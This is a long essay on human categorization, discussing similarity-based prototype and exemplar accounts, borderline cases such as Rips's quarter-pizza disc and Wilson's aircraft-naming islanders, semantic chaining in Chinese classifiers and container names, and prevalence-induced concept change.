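When the stimuli are cards or nonsense words, the experimenters choose the features. Nobody can write down a short list of features for a photograph of a frog, so in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks and cognitive models*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) took the dimensions from computer vision. They asked 2,571 people to sort small photographs into ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 judgments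 of 10,000 photographs, or about 51 for each.

They then applied prototype and exemplar models to four different representations of the same photographs. Two came from neural networks trained on other photographs with the same ten labels, and consisted of 1,024 and 456 numbers per photograph. The third was an older, hand-designed summary of the edges in an image, and the fourth came from a network trained without labels. Both kinds of model predicted people's answers well from the first two representations but not from the other two.

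With the better representations, prototype models also did better than exemplar models, contrary to most laboratory results. In the 2020 journal version, the researchers claim only that prototype models can perform about as well as exemplar models. Either result may depend as much on the networks as on people. The last step of such a network separates the categories using weighted sums, so training tends to move photographs with the same label into the same part of the space. An average summarizes such a compact group well, but it is a poor summary of Medin and Schaffer's categories, because they chose some cards that were closer to members of the other category than to most members of their own.

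The comparison doesn't show that labels made the first two representations better, because the network trained without labels also had a different design and produced only 64 numbers per photograph.

Battleday and colleagues judged their models by how well they predicted people's answers, which did not always match the photograph's official label. On average, 95% of people chose the official label, but for one photograph only 9% did. A model that agreed with the other 91% would count as accurate in this study but wrong if tested against the official labels.

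## A disc and an aircraft that resemble two categories in different respects

People usually put a photograph into the category it looks most like. In 1989, Lance Rips published several experiments designed to find exceptions, including the one about the quarter and the pizza. If the exceptions are real, either people use something besides similarity to decide what a thing is, or they compare it in different respects when judging what it is and when judging what it resembles.

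### Between a quarter and a pizza

Rips had people think of the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could, then imagine a round object halfway between the two in size. They put the quarter at about 1 inch and the pizza at about 5, so the object was 3 inches across. His other pairs also combined a category that hardly varies in some dimension with one that varies a lot. One group judged which category each object belonged to, another which it was more similar to, and a third which it was more typical of. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) gives the overall results.

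| Question | Fixed category (quarter) | Variable category (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Which is it more likely to be? | 37% | 63% |
| Which is it more similar to? | 69% | 31% |
| Which is it more typical of? | 54% | 46% |

The answers about similarity make sense if people compared diameters. Thibaut and Dupont (2023) point out in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* that every quarter is 2 inches smaller than the disc, but only the smallest pizzas are that close to it in size.

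Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found a weaker split. When they described the object by its diameter alone, 67% of participants put it in the variable category, while the answers about similarity divided evenly. According to Hampton, this difference appeared only when people thought aloud as they categorized. The difference disappeared when the description included a typical feature of the fixed category, such as the silver colour of a quarter. Then 77% put the object in the fixed category and 74% found it more similar to that category.

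So people may treat the size of a quarter as a strict rule mainly when they know nothing else about the object and have to explain their answer. But the participants had to choose between "quarter" and "pizza", and a silver disc three inches wide is a very odd pizza as well as an oversized quarter. Those who chose "quarter" may only have found "pizza" less believable.

Thibaut and Dupont avoided this problem by inventing shapes. Twenty-two students in Liège learned two categories of ten shapes, each with four legs and a top. Category A shapes had one leg set apart from the other three, and category B shapes had their legs grouped in two pairs. In one version of the task, six of the A shapes also had a conspicuous mushroom-like top, and six of the B shapes had an angular one. The remaining tops occurred in both categories.

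The students then saw ten new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. Ten of the 11 students who had learned this version categorized the shapes by their legs but judged them more similar to the category with the matching top. The same students made both kinds of judgment, whereas Rips had compared separate groups.

The training labels did not force the students to categorize by legs. No shape with a mushroom top belonged to B, so a student who went by the top whenever it was distinctive, and by the legs otherwise, would have made no mistakes in training. In another version, one shape in each category had the other category's distinctive top, which ruled out this strategy. Only 2 of the 11 students who learned that version gave split answers, because their similarity judgments now mostly followed the legs too. Thibaut and Dupont conclude that categorizing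 and judging similarity are the same process, sometimes applied to different features.

### How much a category can vary

Hampton doesn't think the disc counts against similarity even if the original result is sound. On his version of the prototype account, a thing belongs to a category if its similarity to the prototype passes a threshold, which can be stricter for some categories. Suppose the average pizza is 10 inches across, and people accept pizzas that differ from the average by up to 8 inches but quarters that differ by only up to a tenth of an inch. The disc is 2 inches wider than the average quarter and 7 inches narrower than the average pizza. It is more similar to the quarter, but it meets only the threshold for pizzas.

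This is a good answer, and Hampton cites evidence that people can learn how much a category varies from the examples they meet. But they don't always need examples to know this. A traveller who has seen one foreign coin and one local pie will expect the next coin of that kind to be the same size, but won't expect this of the next pie. A single coin and a single pie show no variation, so the expectation must come from knowing how people make coins and pies.

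Thresholds also don't explain the results of a later experiment by Rips and Collins (1993), which involved only one category at a time. In a group of ten-year-olds and their fathers, for example, heights would cluster around 140 cm and 180 cm. People rated someone of the average height, 160 cm, as more typical of such a group than someone of 140 cm, but less likely to belong to it. No threshold on similarity to the average can include the less similar person and exclude the more similar one. An exemplar account can explain the membership judgment, since hardly anyone in the group is close to 160 cm. But the participants had seen graphs of how common each height was, and Hampton suspects that these prompted them to reason about frequencies, which they might not do when deciding whether something is a chair.

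### Animals that change their appearance

Another of Rips's experiments is harder for Hampton to explain. People read about a creature that at first resembles a bird and later resembles an insect. When hazardous chemicals had caused the change, they judged the altered creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of growing up, they judged the young creature more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect.

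A stricter threshold for birds than for insects can't account for both answers, because the creature looks the same in both stories and only the cause of the change differs. People seem to have reasoned that chemicals can alter how an animal looks without altering what it is, whereas a caterpillar-like stage belongs to the animal it grows into.

Hampton accepts that the result appears to break the link between similarity and membership, but he has several objections to the experiment. The same people answered all the questions about a story, so they may have felt they should vary their answers. They couldn't say that the creature had been a bird and was now an insect, because they had to choose one category for its whole life. They also disagreed a good deal about which category to choose.

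The psychologist Frank Keil had told children similar stories, including one in which doctors make a raccoon look just like a skunk. Young children tended to say it had become a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. Keil concluded that children come to rely less on appearance and more on a theory of what makes an animal the kind it is.

Adults don't follow such a theory as strictly as this suggests. Hampton described an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet during development, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the participants agreed that it was really a zebra. Just as few thought that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange if special growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon. The comparison with Keil isn't exact, since a diet during development might change an animal more deeply than an operation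 on its coat. Still, most participants gave more weight to the animal's appearance and behaviour than to its parentage.

### Theories behind categories

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that background theories, not similarity, hold categories together. Like Goodman, they thought something has to select the respects before anyone can compare two things. Bloch-Mullins quotes their remark that neither a plum nor a lawnmower can hear well. They thought people's knowledge of how the world works rules out most such likenesses.

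In one of their examples, a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, and the other guests conclude he is drunk. They need not have seen a drunk person do this before, and probably no one would list "jumps into pools fully dressed" as a feature of drunk people. The guests apply the word because drunkenness would explain what he did. Murphy and Medin therefore described similarity as "at least as much a consequence as a cause of conceptual coherence", in a passage that Medin and colleagues quote.

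Doctors do something comparable when they reclassify a syndrome as a disease. A syndrome, as Hampton explains in *Similarity and Categorization*, is a cluster of symptoms, and a patient can have more or fewer of them. Once researchers discover that an infection causes most of the cases, doctors classify by the infection. The symptoms now matter mainly as evidence of it, so a patient with few symptoms may clearly have the disease, while one with all the usual symptoms may have something else.

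Hampton replies that people use a theory of this kind to choose which features to compare, but they still have to compare them. Parentage, internal organs and function are all features, and he denies that similarity was ever meant to cover only appearances. On this view, the older children called the raccoon a raccoon because it was more similar to other raccoons in respects they now considered important. A study that Bloch-Mullins cites supports this view. Its participants gave more weight to features that cause other features, both when they categorized and when they rated similarity.

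But this reply can accommodate almost any result. Its defenders can say that ancestry had more weight if people answer "raccoon" and that appearance did if they answer "skunk". Bloch-Mullins adds that the explanation becomes circular if a feature is relevant to similarity only because people use it to categorize. In *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen use a single exemplar model to reinterpret many results that looked like rule-following, which shows how much a flexible account can accommodate.

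Hampton says it would be empty to claim that people form the category "triangle" by similarity because all triangles have three sides. Similarity has to mean more than sharing one defining feature, so an account based on it should predict that features trade off against one another. The creature with zebra parents supports that prediction, because its horse-like appearance and behaviour outweighed its ancestry for most people. The shapes in Liège count against it, because the students completely ignored a conspicuous top when the legs indicated the other category. Giving tops a weight of zero would fit this result, but it would reduce similarity to having the right legs.

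He also proposes a more general test. If membership depends on similarity to a prototype, and people's ratings of how typical an item is measure that similarity, a more typical item should never be less likely to count as a member. Hampton checked this with McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items in 17 everyday categories. After he corrected for differences between the lists, typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in how many people accepted an item as a member. Some of this relationship comes from easy cases, such as whether a car is an animal. But for the 324 items on which people disagreed most, the correlation between predicted and actual acceptance was still 0.85.

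There were 36 clear exceptions. Aquatic mammals, for example, seemed more typical of fish than one would expect from the number of people who called them fish. Hampton suggests that appearance may count for more in judgments of typicality than in judgments of membership. This is plausible, but weighting features differently in the two judgments could explain any exception, so the test could not refute the account.

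Medin and colleagues reasonably argue that flexible similarity isn't empty if one can establish systematic rules for how it changes. By that standard, Hampton's view is testable whenever he states in advance which features matter and roughly how much. The claim that people categorize by similarity in *some* respects isn't testable by itself, and most of the explanation then comes from the theories that Murphy and Medin had in mind. People may also use these theories to do more than choose features from a ready-made list, since the guests at the party had to work out how jumping into the pool was related to drinking.

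### Wilson's islanders

In the cases so far, some further fact about the object could often settle the argument. In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described a case in which no such fact could. An isolated people, whom he calls Druids, know birds but have never come across an aircraft. They call it a bird if they first see one in flight, but a house if they first find one on the ground. Either way, they think they are using the word as they always have.

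*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* discusses Henry Jackman's version, in which an islander called Edwin calls birds "aves". Before the aircraft arrives, Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Both beliefs fit everything he has seen. The aircraft flies but isn't alive, so he has to give up one of these beliefs.

Suppose Edwin sees the aircraft overhead and calls it an ave. When it lands, he finds that it is a machine and gives up his belief that all aves are alive. Jackman thinks that Edwin would take himself to have meant "flying thing" all along. If Edwin instead first finds the aircraft after it has crashed, he calls it a house, and perhaps gives up a belief that all houses are wooden. When he learns that it used to fly, he decides that some flying things aren't aves, and takes himself to have meant "bird" all along.

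This is a thought experiment, and Edwin might not behave like that. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* finds it more natural for him to withdraw the word once he has seen the machine up close. But people have extended real words in much the same way. English speakers say that an aircraft flies and has wings, and they hardly think of this as a figure of speech, although the word "wing" was used for birds long before anyone built an aircraft.

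By the end of both stories, Edwin knows the same things about the aircraft, namely that it flies, carries people and isn't alive. He isn't missing any information, unlike the people who imagined the disc, who could have learned a lot from a simple test such as biting it. Hampton draws the same distinction for medical diagnosis. Before doctors know the cause of a syndrome, a borderline case reflects an unclear concept, but once they have a test for the disease, it reflects missing information.

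According to *temporal externalism*, Edwin can be right in both stories that he has always meant the same thing, because what a word applies to now depends partly on how people use it later. "Ave" would already have covered aircraft if he was going to see one in flight, but not if he was going to find one on the ground. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman argues that people credit earlier speakers with more definite meanings than their usage up to that time could support. If they are right to do so, either later usage helps fix the meaning, or meaning doesn't rest on usage at all. Jackman prefers the first option.

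*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin would need a belief about aves that already allowed for events nobody could foresee. One can intend "water" to mean whatever stuff is in the lakes without knowing what it is, because the stuff is already there for the word to refer to, but the aircraft hasn't arrived yet. A defender might reply that meaning can depend on things a speaker has no beliefs about, as some philosophers already hold for facts about the present.

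Even if temporal externalism is true, it doesn't help Edwin choose a word. The thing in front of him will turn out to be an ave if he and his neighbours settle on calling it one, so he can't use the word's meaning to decide what to call it. A simpler description is that "ave" had no definite application to aircraft, and that Edwin made a choice which felt like a discovery. On this description he can't claim that he was always right, but nothing he said about birds becomes false.

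### Open texture and samples

In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this kind of gap as the *open texture* of most empirical concepts. People haven't decided in advance how these concepts apply in every possible situation. He asks what one would say if a cat suddenly grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life in circumstances where cats never do. One could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the existing use of "cat" doesn't determine which.

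Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. A word like "heap" is vague because people already hesitate over real piles of sand, though they could agree on a minimum number of grains. "Ave" was not vague in this way. Edwin had probably never hesitated over it, since everything that flew on the island was alive. He could have defined it to exclude flying fish, but only if he had thought of them, and a different kind of unforeseen case might still arise.

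Putnam's account of words for natural substances might seem to settle whether an aircraft can be an ave. Putnam (1973) holds in *Meaning and Reference* that when someone points to a glass and calls the liquid in it "water", the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as that sample. So, as in Rey's example, something could resemble water without being water. If "ave" works like this, with the island's birds as samples, then biology determines what counts as an ave, so aircraft were never aves and Edwin was wrong to call one an ave even if he saw it in flight.

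But something can be the same as a sample in one respect and different in another. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam says that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. Chemists usually care about what a substance is made of, because this explains much of its behaviour. Given that interest, people who ignore composition can all be wrong about whether two samples are the same liquid.

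Edwin had no such settled interest. He used "ave" for things that were both alive and able to fly, and never had to ask which of these properties made something the same as his samples. Putnam's account would answer that question if Edwin had meant to pick out a biological kind, but it can't show that he did.

### When respects conflict

The most direct way to handle the aircraft is to add up weighted differences. In the simplest version, Edwin compares the aircraft with birds and houses in three respects.

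| | Flies | Alive | Holds people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | yes | yes | no |
| House | no | no | yes |
| Aircraft | yes | no | yes |

The aircraft differs from birds in two respects and from houses in one, so with equal weights it is classified as a house. If the three weights add up to 1, the aircraft is closer to birds only when flight has a weight above 0.5. Seeing the aircraft overhead might raise that weight to 0.6, and its distance would then be 0.4 from birds and 0.6 from houses. If Edwin finds it on the ground and flight has a weight of 0.2, its distance is 0.8 from birds and 0.2 from houses.

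He can't tell from his earlier experience which weights to use. Birds and houses differ in all three respects, so their names fit different weightings, as with the red triangle. Other familiar things don't help much either. For example, he could distinguish birds from pigs by flight alone or by the combination of being able to fly and being alive.

When people know only the disc's diameter, the thresholds that Hampton describes are more useful than a weighted sum, because there is little to add up. When they also know that the disc is silver, they can combine size and colour, and most of Smith and Sloman's participants apparently gave colour more weight. Adding up features in this way is a poor test of whether something is really a quarter, because a souvenir with enough coin-like features would pass despite being the wrong size and not legal tender.

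It is better to classify coins by a single respect. A disc is a quarter if the mint issued it as one, and a perfect copy made in someone's garage is not a quarter, however similar it is. A genuine quarter that someone has hammered into a three-inch disc is arguably still a quarter, though a damaged one. Size is good evidence only because people rarely alter coins this way. Pizzas have no official issuer, but a disc made of metal cannot be a pizza.

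The islanders could also let one respect decide, but they would need a reason to choose it. Being alive is a good candidate because it supports more predictions about a bird than flight does, such as that it will eat, lay eggs and die. Someone who wants to know what might fall out of the sky has a better reason to choose flight. Adopting the rule "only living things are aves" would make later decisions consistent, but it wouldn't show that Edwin had been following that rule before.

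The islanders could also split the concept into "live aves" and "made aves", and drop the question of which are the real ones. Putnam discusses a similar case, jade. Chemists found that the name covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people kept "jade" for both. Splitting loses little if everyone knows all the facts, but it leaves old promises unclear. If Edwin's grandfather swore never to harm an ave, his family still has to decide whether they may take an aircraft apart for its metal.

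Splitting would not help with the disc. We don't need to revise the concepts of a quarter and a pizza just because someone has described an object by its diameter, and hardly anyone needs a separate word for round things three inches wide.

It makes much more sense to withhold a verdict on the disc. It could be a coaster, in which case both permitted answers are wrong. Hampton notes that Rips's questions all presuppose that the object belongs fully to one category or the other. "I can't tell yet" would be a good answer, and a closer look would probably show what the disc is.

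Looking more closely won't settle the question for Edwin, but he can leave it open as long as nothing depends on the answer. Suppose the islanders knock before entering a house, to avoid disturbing the people inside, and cover their fish when an ave flies over, because aves steal fish. They should knock on the door of an aircraft with people in it, and they needn't cover their fish when one flies over. They can work this out from the purpose of each custom without deciding whether the aircraft is really an ave or a house. But if they start calling it one or the other, they will also compare later arrivals with it. If they call it an ave, for example, a helicopter sitting in a field may then be an ave because it looks like the aircraft.

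## Containers, Chinese classifiers and categories that grow link by link

Linguists use the term *chaining* for the spread of a word to things that resemble something it already applies to, even if that thing is far from the original cases. An example is a helicopter that counts as an ave because it looks like an aircraft.

### From sticks to injections

The best-known example comes from the linguist George Lakoff's book *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987). An English speaker can say "one pencil", but a Japanese speaker has to put a *classifier* between the number and the noun, and different classifiers go with different groups of nouns. The classifier *hon* typically goes with long, thin objects such as pencils, sticks and trees. It can also go with martial arts contests, which involve swords, and injections, which involve needles.

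Habibi, Kemp and Xu (2020) point out in *Chaining and the growth of linguistic categories* that a sword contest and an injection have little in common, and both belong to the category of *hon* only because each is linked to its central members. The respect in which things are linked also changes along the chain. A sword is like a stick in shape, but a contest isn't like a sword in shape or in any other respect one would normally compare. It is connected to swords because people fight with them. People fight in uniforms too, so the chain makes sense of *hon* afterwards, but nobody could have predicted from sticks alone that the word would spread to contests.

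Lakoff called categories like this *radial* because their chains spread out from a central core. Habibi and colleagues note that a category can have chains without a core. If a category starts with a single member and grows by repeatedly adding something similar to a randomly chosen existing member, it may become a network with no centre. So chaining is compatible with the exemplar account as well as the prototype account, which Lakoff's followers have usually preferred.

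### Sixty containers in three languages

Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999), in *Knowing versus Naming*, showed people photographs of 60 household containers, mostly bottles, jars and the like. Speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese gave each one the name they thought best. Xu, Regier and Malt (2015), in *Semantic chaining and efficient communication*, reanalysed the answers, using the most common noun for each container.

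| Language | Speakers | Different nouns | Containers under the most common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 28 | 7 | 19, 16 and 15 |
| Spanish | 51 | 15 | 28, 6 and 6 |
| Chinese | 50 | 5 | 40 and 10 |

Malt and colleagues found that the three groups judged the similarities among the containers in much the same way, although they named them so differently. *The Relation of Similarity to Naming*, an earlier study that compared Chinese and English speakers using 60 containers, also found that the two groups' similarity judgments largely matched while the boundaries between their names differed.

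If similarity alone determined what a word applies to, people who agreed about the similarities would divide the containers in the same way. There are two ways to defend similarity against this result. People may weight the respects differently when they choose a name than when they judge overall similarity, as the students in Liège did with their four-legged shapes. Or English and Chinese speakers may compare things in the same way but start from different known cases. A child in Shanghai and a child in Pennsylvania hear different names for the containers at home, and each extends those names to whatever is most similar. This second defence is plausible, but it makes a word's extension depend on its history as well as on similarity.

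### A history of the bottle

Xu and colleagues tested whether container names had grown in this way. They measured the similarity of two containers by the proportion of English and Chinese speakers who had sorted them into the same pile. To date each container, they searched a large collection of American books from 1800 to 2000 for its English name, such as "detergent bottle", and found the year the phrase began to catch on. They then took the containers in order of date and used three rules to predict each one's name from the names of earlier ones. The chaining rule was the nearest-neighbour rule, the clustering rule added up similarities as an exemplar account does, and the majority rule chose the category with the most members.

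The chaining rule was the most accurate in all three languages. It did worse, on average, when the researchers shuffled the dates 100,000 times for each language, which is good evidence that the historical order matters. The English bottles include the glass bottle (1801), the iodine bottle (1857), the baby bottle (1928), the detergent bottle (1954) and the spray bottle (1962). They form short chains around a few hubs, including the iodine bottle and the baby bottle, rather than one long chain.

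The dates are rough, though. The researchers used English phrases to date the containers for all three languages, because the Chinese and Spanish records were too sparse. Nine of the 60 containers share the phrase "glass jar" and another nine share "plastic container", so the containers within each group can't be ordered by date. Xu, Regier and Malt also report, in *Supplementary material for Historical semantic chaining and efficient communication*, that the advantage of chaining over clustering was larger than in data with shuffled names for English and Chinese. The Spanish result fell short of the usual threshold (p < 0.08), perhaps because Spanish has so many small categories.

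The chaining rule also can't predict when people will coin a new name. Whenever a container had a name that no earlier container had, the rule's prediction was wrong, and the researchers added the name to its list. So the model explains how existing names spread, but not why Spanish speakers use 15 nouns where Chinese speakers use 5.

Xu and colleagues tested whether long chains make words less useful, since a listener who hears the word has to consider many dissimilar things. They modelled a listener who hears a name and assigns each object a probability of being the one the speaker means. If the right object has a probability of p, the listener still lacks log₂(1/p) bits of the information needed to identify it, which is 2 bits for a probability of a quarter and 3 bits for an eighth. They averaged the missing information over all the containers, giving more weight to those that people mention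 more often. For each language they also generated 100,000 imaginary chained systems with the same number and sizes of categories. In all three languages, the real system left significantly less information missing than the imaginary ones.

This suggests that the need to be understood limits how a chain can grow, though it doesn't identify the mechanism. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends a related account of efficient communication to animal names and to Dutch and French container names.

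### The order of arrival

History can matter even when everyone agrees about every distance. In a simple example, category A has one paradigm case, at 0 on a line, and category B has one, at 10. Three new items arrive one at a time, at 3, 5 and 7.

```
0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
A        ?     ?     ?        B
```

Under the nearest-neighbour rule, the item at 3 joins A because it is 3 units from A's paradigm case and 7 from B's. The item at 5 then joins A because it is 2 units from the item at 3 and 5 from B's paradigm case. The item at 7 also joins A, because it is 2 units from the item at 5 and 3 from B's paradigm case. If the items arrive in the opposite order, all three join B, because each is closer to an existing member of B than to A's paradigm case.

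| Rule | Arriving as 3, 5, 7 | Arriving as 7, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | all three join A | all three join B |
| Summed similarity, e^(−d) | all three join A | all three join B |
| Average of the current members | 3 and 5 join A, 7 joins B | 7 and 5 join B, 3 joins A |
| Distance to the paradigm cases only | 3 joins A, 7 joins B, 5 is a tie | the same |

A prototype that moves as members join allows some drift, since the item at 5 still goes to whichever category got the first new member. Only the rule that compares everything with the original cases is unaffected by the order, and it doesn't assign the item at 5 to any category.

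Two communities could therefore start with the same paradigm cases, compare things in the same respects, follow the same rule correctly, and still disagree about all three items. Drift can go even further if items arrive one unit apart, starting from A's end of the line. The nearest-neighbour rule then extends A as far as 8, next to B's paradigm case.

### Classifiers for new nouns

Habibi and colleagues tested similar rules on a much larger scale. Chinese requires classifiers too, so speakers must choose one for every new noun. The word for "referendum", for example, first appears in the researchers' data around 2000, with the classifier *cì*. Speakers already used *cì* with nearby nouns such as those for "employment", "funding" and "speech", while they used *xiàng* with the nouns for "extension" and "estimate".

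The researchers started with an existing list of 57,966 pairs of classifiers and nouns. They removed pairs that occurred only once and classifiers that went with fewer than ten nouns, then used a collection of Chinese books to find when each remaining pair first appeared. This left 8,371 pairs with 4,045 nouns. Their models had to predict the classifiers in pairs that first appeared from 1951 to 2003, using only pairs from earlier years.

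To measure similarity, they used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program calculates from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. They embedded the English translations of the nouns, because embeddings based on modern Chinese text would already reflect which classifiers people use with which nouns. Three native speakers checked a sample of 100 translations and found at least 95 acceptable.

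The thirteen similarity rules were:

- ten nearest-neighbour rules, with *k* from 1 to 10;
- an exemplar rule with similarities of e^(−d²);
- the same exemplar rule with an adjustable sensitivity, which the researchers set each year from earlier data;
- a prototype rule that used the average of a classifier's nouns.

The exemplar rules are close relatives of the Generalized Context Model, except that similarity depends on the square of the distance.

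Habibi and colleagues combined each rule with two *priors*, or assumptions about how likely each classifier is before one considers the noun. One prior treated all classifiers as equally likely. The other made a classifier's probability proportional to the number of different nouns it already went with. Suppose one classifier goes with 30 nouns and another with 10, and their similarity scores for a new noun are 0.5 and 0.9. The second classifier scores higher under the equal prior, but the first scores higher under the size-based prior, because 30 × 0.5 = 15 and 10 × 0.9 = 9.

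Random guessing among the 127 classifiers was right 1.6% of the time, and always choosing the classifier with the most nouns was right 29.6% of the time. The best model was the exemplar rule without adjustable sensitivity, combined with the size-based prior. Adjusting the sensitivity did not help, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the earlier data. The size-based prior improved 12 of the 13 rules. Using more neighbours also helped, but none of the nearest-neighbour rules did as well as the prototype rule, which did worse than the best exemplar rule.

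Even the best model stays below 40% on the researchers' chart, so the gain from similarity over choosing the biggest category is modest. Some of its mistakes are near misses. For example, it gave the word for "merger" a classifier for events, when the books had one for business transactions. Another mistake, giving the noun for an aircraft model a classifier for people, probably comes from the translation, since "model" in English can also mean a person.

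These results are evidence against a simple prototype account of how classifiers grow, but weaker evidence against Lakoff. As Habibi and colleagues acknowledge, an average of points is a crude version of a radial category. Their space also cannot represent the fact that people give injections *with* needles, so none of their rules could follow the link that explains *hon*.

They also ran a simulation to test whether the two accounts produce categories of different shapes. Each run started with three random points in a square, one for each category, and then added random points one at a time. They sorted the same points separately with the exemplar rule, with a prototype that moved as members joined, and with a prototype that stayed at the starting point. They measured a category's size as the area inside the smallest outline without dents that encloses all its members. Over 500 runs, the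 exemplar rule produced the largest categories on average, the moving prototype smaller ones, and the fixed prototype the smallest. Although the exemplar categories were larger, they were about as easy to tell apart from one another as the moving-prototype ones, and both were easier to tell apart than the fixed-prototype ones.

Chaining by a single nearest neighbour had done best for containers. It also did best in *Algorithms in the historical emergence of word senses* (Ramiro, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2018), which predicted the order in which English words acquired new senses. Habibi and colleagues aren't sure why classifiers are different, but they suggest that the measure of similarity may be responsible, since the earlier studies used human judgments or a thesaurus-like classification instead of embeddings. If so, the ranking of the rules depends partly on how researchers represent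 the items, as it did with the ten thousand photographs.

### Between one prototype and every exemplar

Yu and Xu (2025), in *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, put prototype and exemplar chaining on a single scale. Their model divides the things a word already applies to into clusters and remembers only the average of each cluster. A new item's similarity to the word is its average similarity to these cluster centres. The model chooses the clusters that minimize

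(sum of squared distances from each item to its cluster's centre) + λ × (number of clusters).

λ is the penalty for each centre the model stores. Suppose a word applies to items at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line. A single cluster has its centre at 5, and the squared distances add up to 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82. Two clusters, centred at 0.5 and 9.5, reduce the sum to 1, and four clusters reduce it to 0. If λ is above 81, one cluster gives the lowest total of squared distances and penalties, and the model is a prototype model. If λ is below 0.5, each item gets its own cluster, and the model is an exemplar model. For values in between, the model stores two centres, which seems a sensible summary of these four items.

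Yu and Xu tested the model on new combinations of verbs and nouns in English books from 1850 to 2000, such as "store" with "password". For each new noun, the model had to pick the right verb from 100 candidates. With an intermediate value of λ, it was much more accurate than the prototype model. The exemplar model was more accurate still, but by less than one percentage point, and it stored more than 32 times as many centres. For adjectives the exemplar model needed about four times as much memory as the intermediate one, and for Chinese classifiers only about twice as much, apparently because classifiers group such varied nouns that a few averages can't summarize them.

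The clusters are also easy to interpret. The nouns that were used with "store in" formed four clusters in the 1900s and seven in the 1980s, including new ones for biology and information technology.

Yu and Xu also compared their model with people's ratings of how much 37 English words had changed in meaning between the early nineteenth and late twentieth centuries. The correlation was 0.27 for the intermediate model, 0.25 for the prototype model and about zero for the exemplar model. With so few words, the difference between the intermediate and prototype models means very little. The results for new word combinations are much stronger and suggest that speakers could extend words about as they do without remembering every past use, though they don't show that speakers store clusters.

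The model has trouble with metaphors such as "arrive at a conclusion", where the new use is far from the old ones. It also misses changes that involve no new combination of words, as with "save my key", which once meant keeping a piece of metal and can now mean storing a string of characters.

### When blue dots become rare

A category can also widen when its members become rare, even if no new kind of thing appears. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked them to call each one blue or purple. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, people saw neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and judged innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. The effect persisted when the researchers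 warned people about it, and even when they both told people to resist it and paid them to do so.

One possible explanation is that people compare each dot with recent ones instead of with a fixed idea of blue. Suppose shades run from 0 (purple) to 10 (blue), and someone calls a dot blue if it is in the bluer half of the range they have seen recently. While the dots range from 0 to 10, the boundary is at 5. If the bluest dots disappear and the range shrinks to 0–6, the boundary moves to 3, and a dot at 4 changes from purple to blue.

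But rarity doesn't always widen a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that many studies, mostly of visual search, have found the opposite. When targets are rare, such as weapons in luggage X-rays, people miss a higher proportion of them and become less willing to call an unclear item a target. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general warning that concepts expand as problems become rare. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page nominates the 2018 study for replication, describing the effect as robust across several contexts but in need of corroboration from new data.

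### Growth, mistake or a new concept

The people who judged the dots were making a mistake if their task was to apply one standard throughout. Those whom Levari and colleagues paid to resist the change had a clear reason to keep giving the same shade the same name. People who called the first plastic bottles "bottles" made no comparable mistake, because nobody was trying to restrict the word to glass. Chinese classifiers have hardly any standard apart from how speakers use them, so if speakers settle on *cì* for referendums, *cì* is correct.

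In the example on the line, people who had only the two paradigm cases on the first day would have had no answer for the item at 5. If it later joins A because an item at 3 came first, the chain has filled a gap, much as the islanders did when they named the aircraft. But those people would have put the item at 7 in B without hesitation. A chain that brings it into A overturns a classification that was clear from the original cases, even though each step seemed reasonable.

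Whether that is a mistake depends on whether people still want the category for the same purpose. Suppose a paint shop mixes each batch of a shade to match the previous batch. Nobody can see the difference between one batch and the next, but the twentieth may look quite different from the first. This is a mistake, because a customer who comes back for another tin wants it to match the wall. The shop should keep a card with the original shade and compare every batch with it. If the owner decides the new shade sells better, she can keep it, but she should give it a new name.

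An ethics committee is a harder case. If it receives fewer seriously harmful proposals, it has more time for minor problems and may reasonably look into things it used to let pass. Its priorities have then changed, but a proposal it would have approved last year doesn't become unethical because this year's other proposals are better. The committee could check whether its standards have shifted by mixing some old proposals in with the new ones and seeing whether it reaches the same decisions on them.

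Anchoring a category to its original cases means that the order in which things turn up doesn't affect how they are classified, and that a single mislabelled item can't draw in others. But it discards whatever people have learned since. Someone who compared every container with the glass bottles of 1801 would have made little use of later discoveries about what makes a bottle convenient. In the simulation by Habibi and colleagues, prototypes that never moved also produced the categories that were hardest to tell apart. Anchoring also doesn't settle which similarities count, such as whether a bottle has to be made of glass.

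A compromise is to let categories grow by chaining but limit how far any member can be from the original case. With a limit of 6 units in the example, A can take in the items at 3 and 5 but not the one at 7, which goes to B. If the items arrive in the opposite order, B takes in the items at 7 and 5, and the one at 3 goes to A. The category of the item at 5 still depends on which neighbour arrived first, but chaining can't change the first-day answers about the other two. The distances don't determine the limit, but the paint shop could find one by testing how large a difference its customers notice on a wall.

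## Images and a video game in which familiar cues conflict

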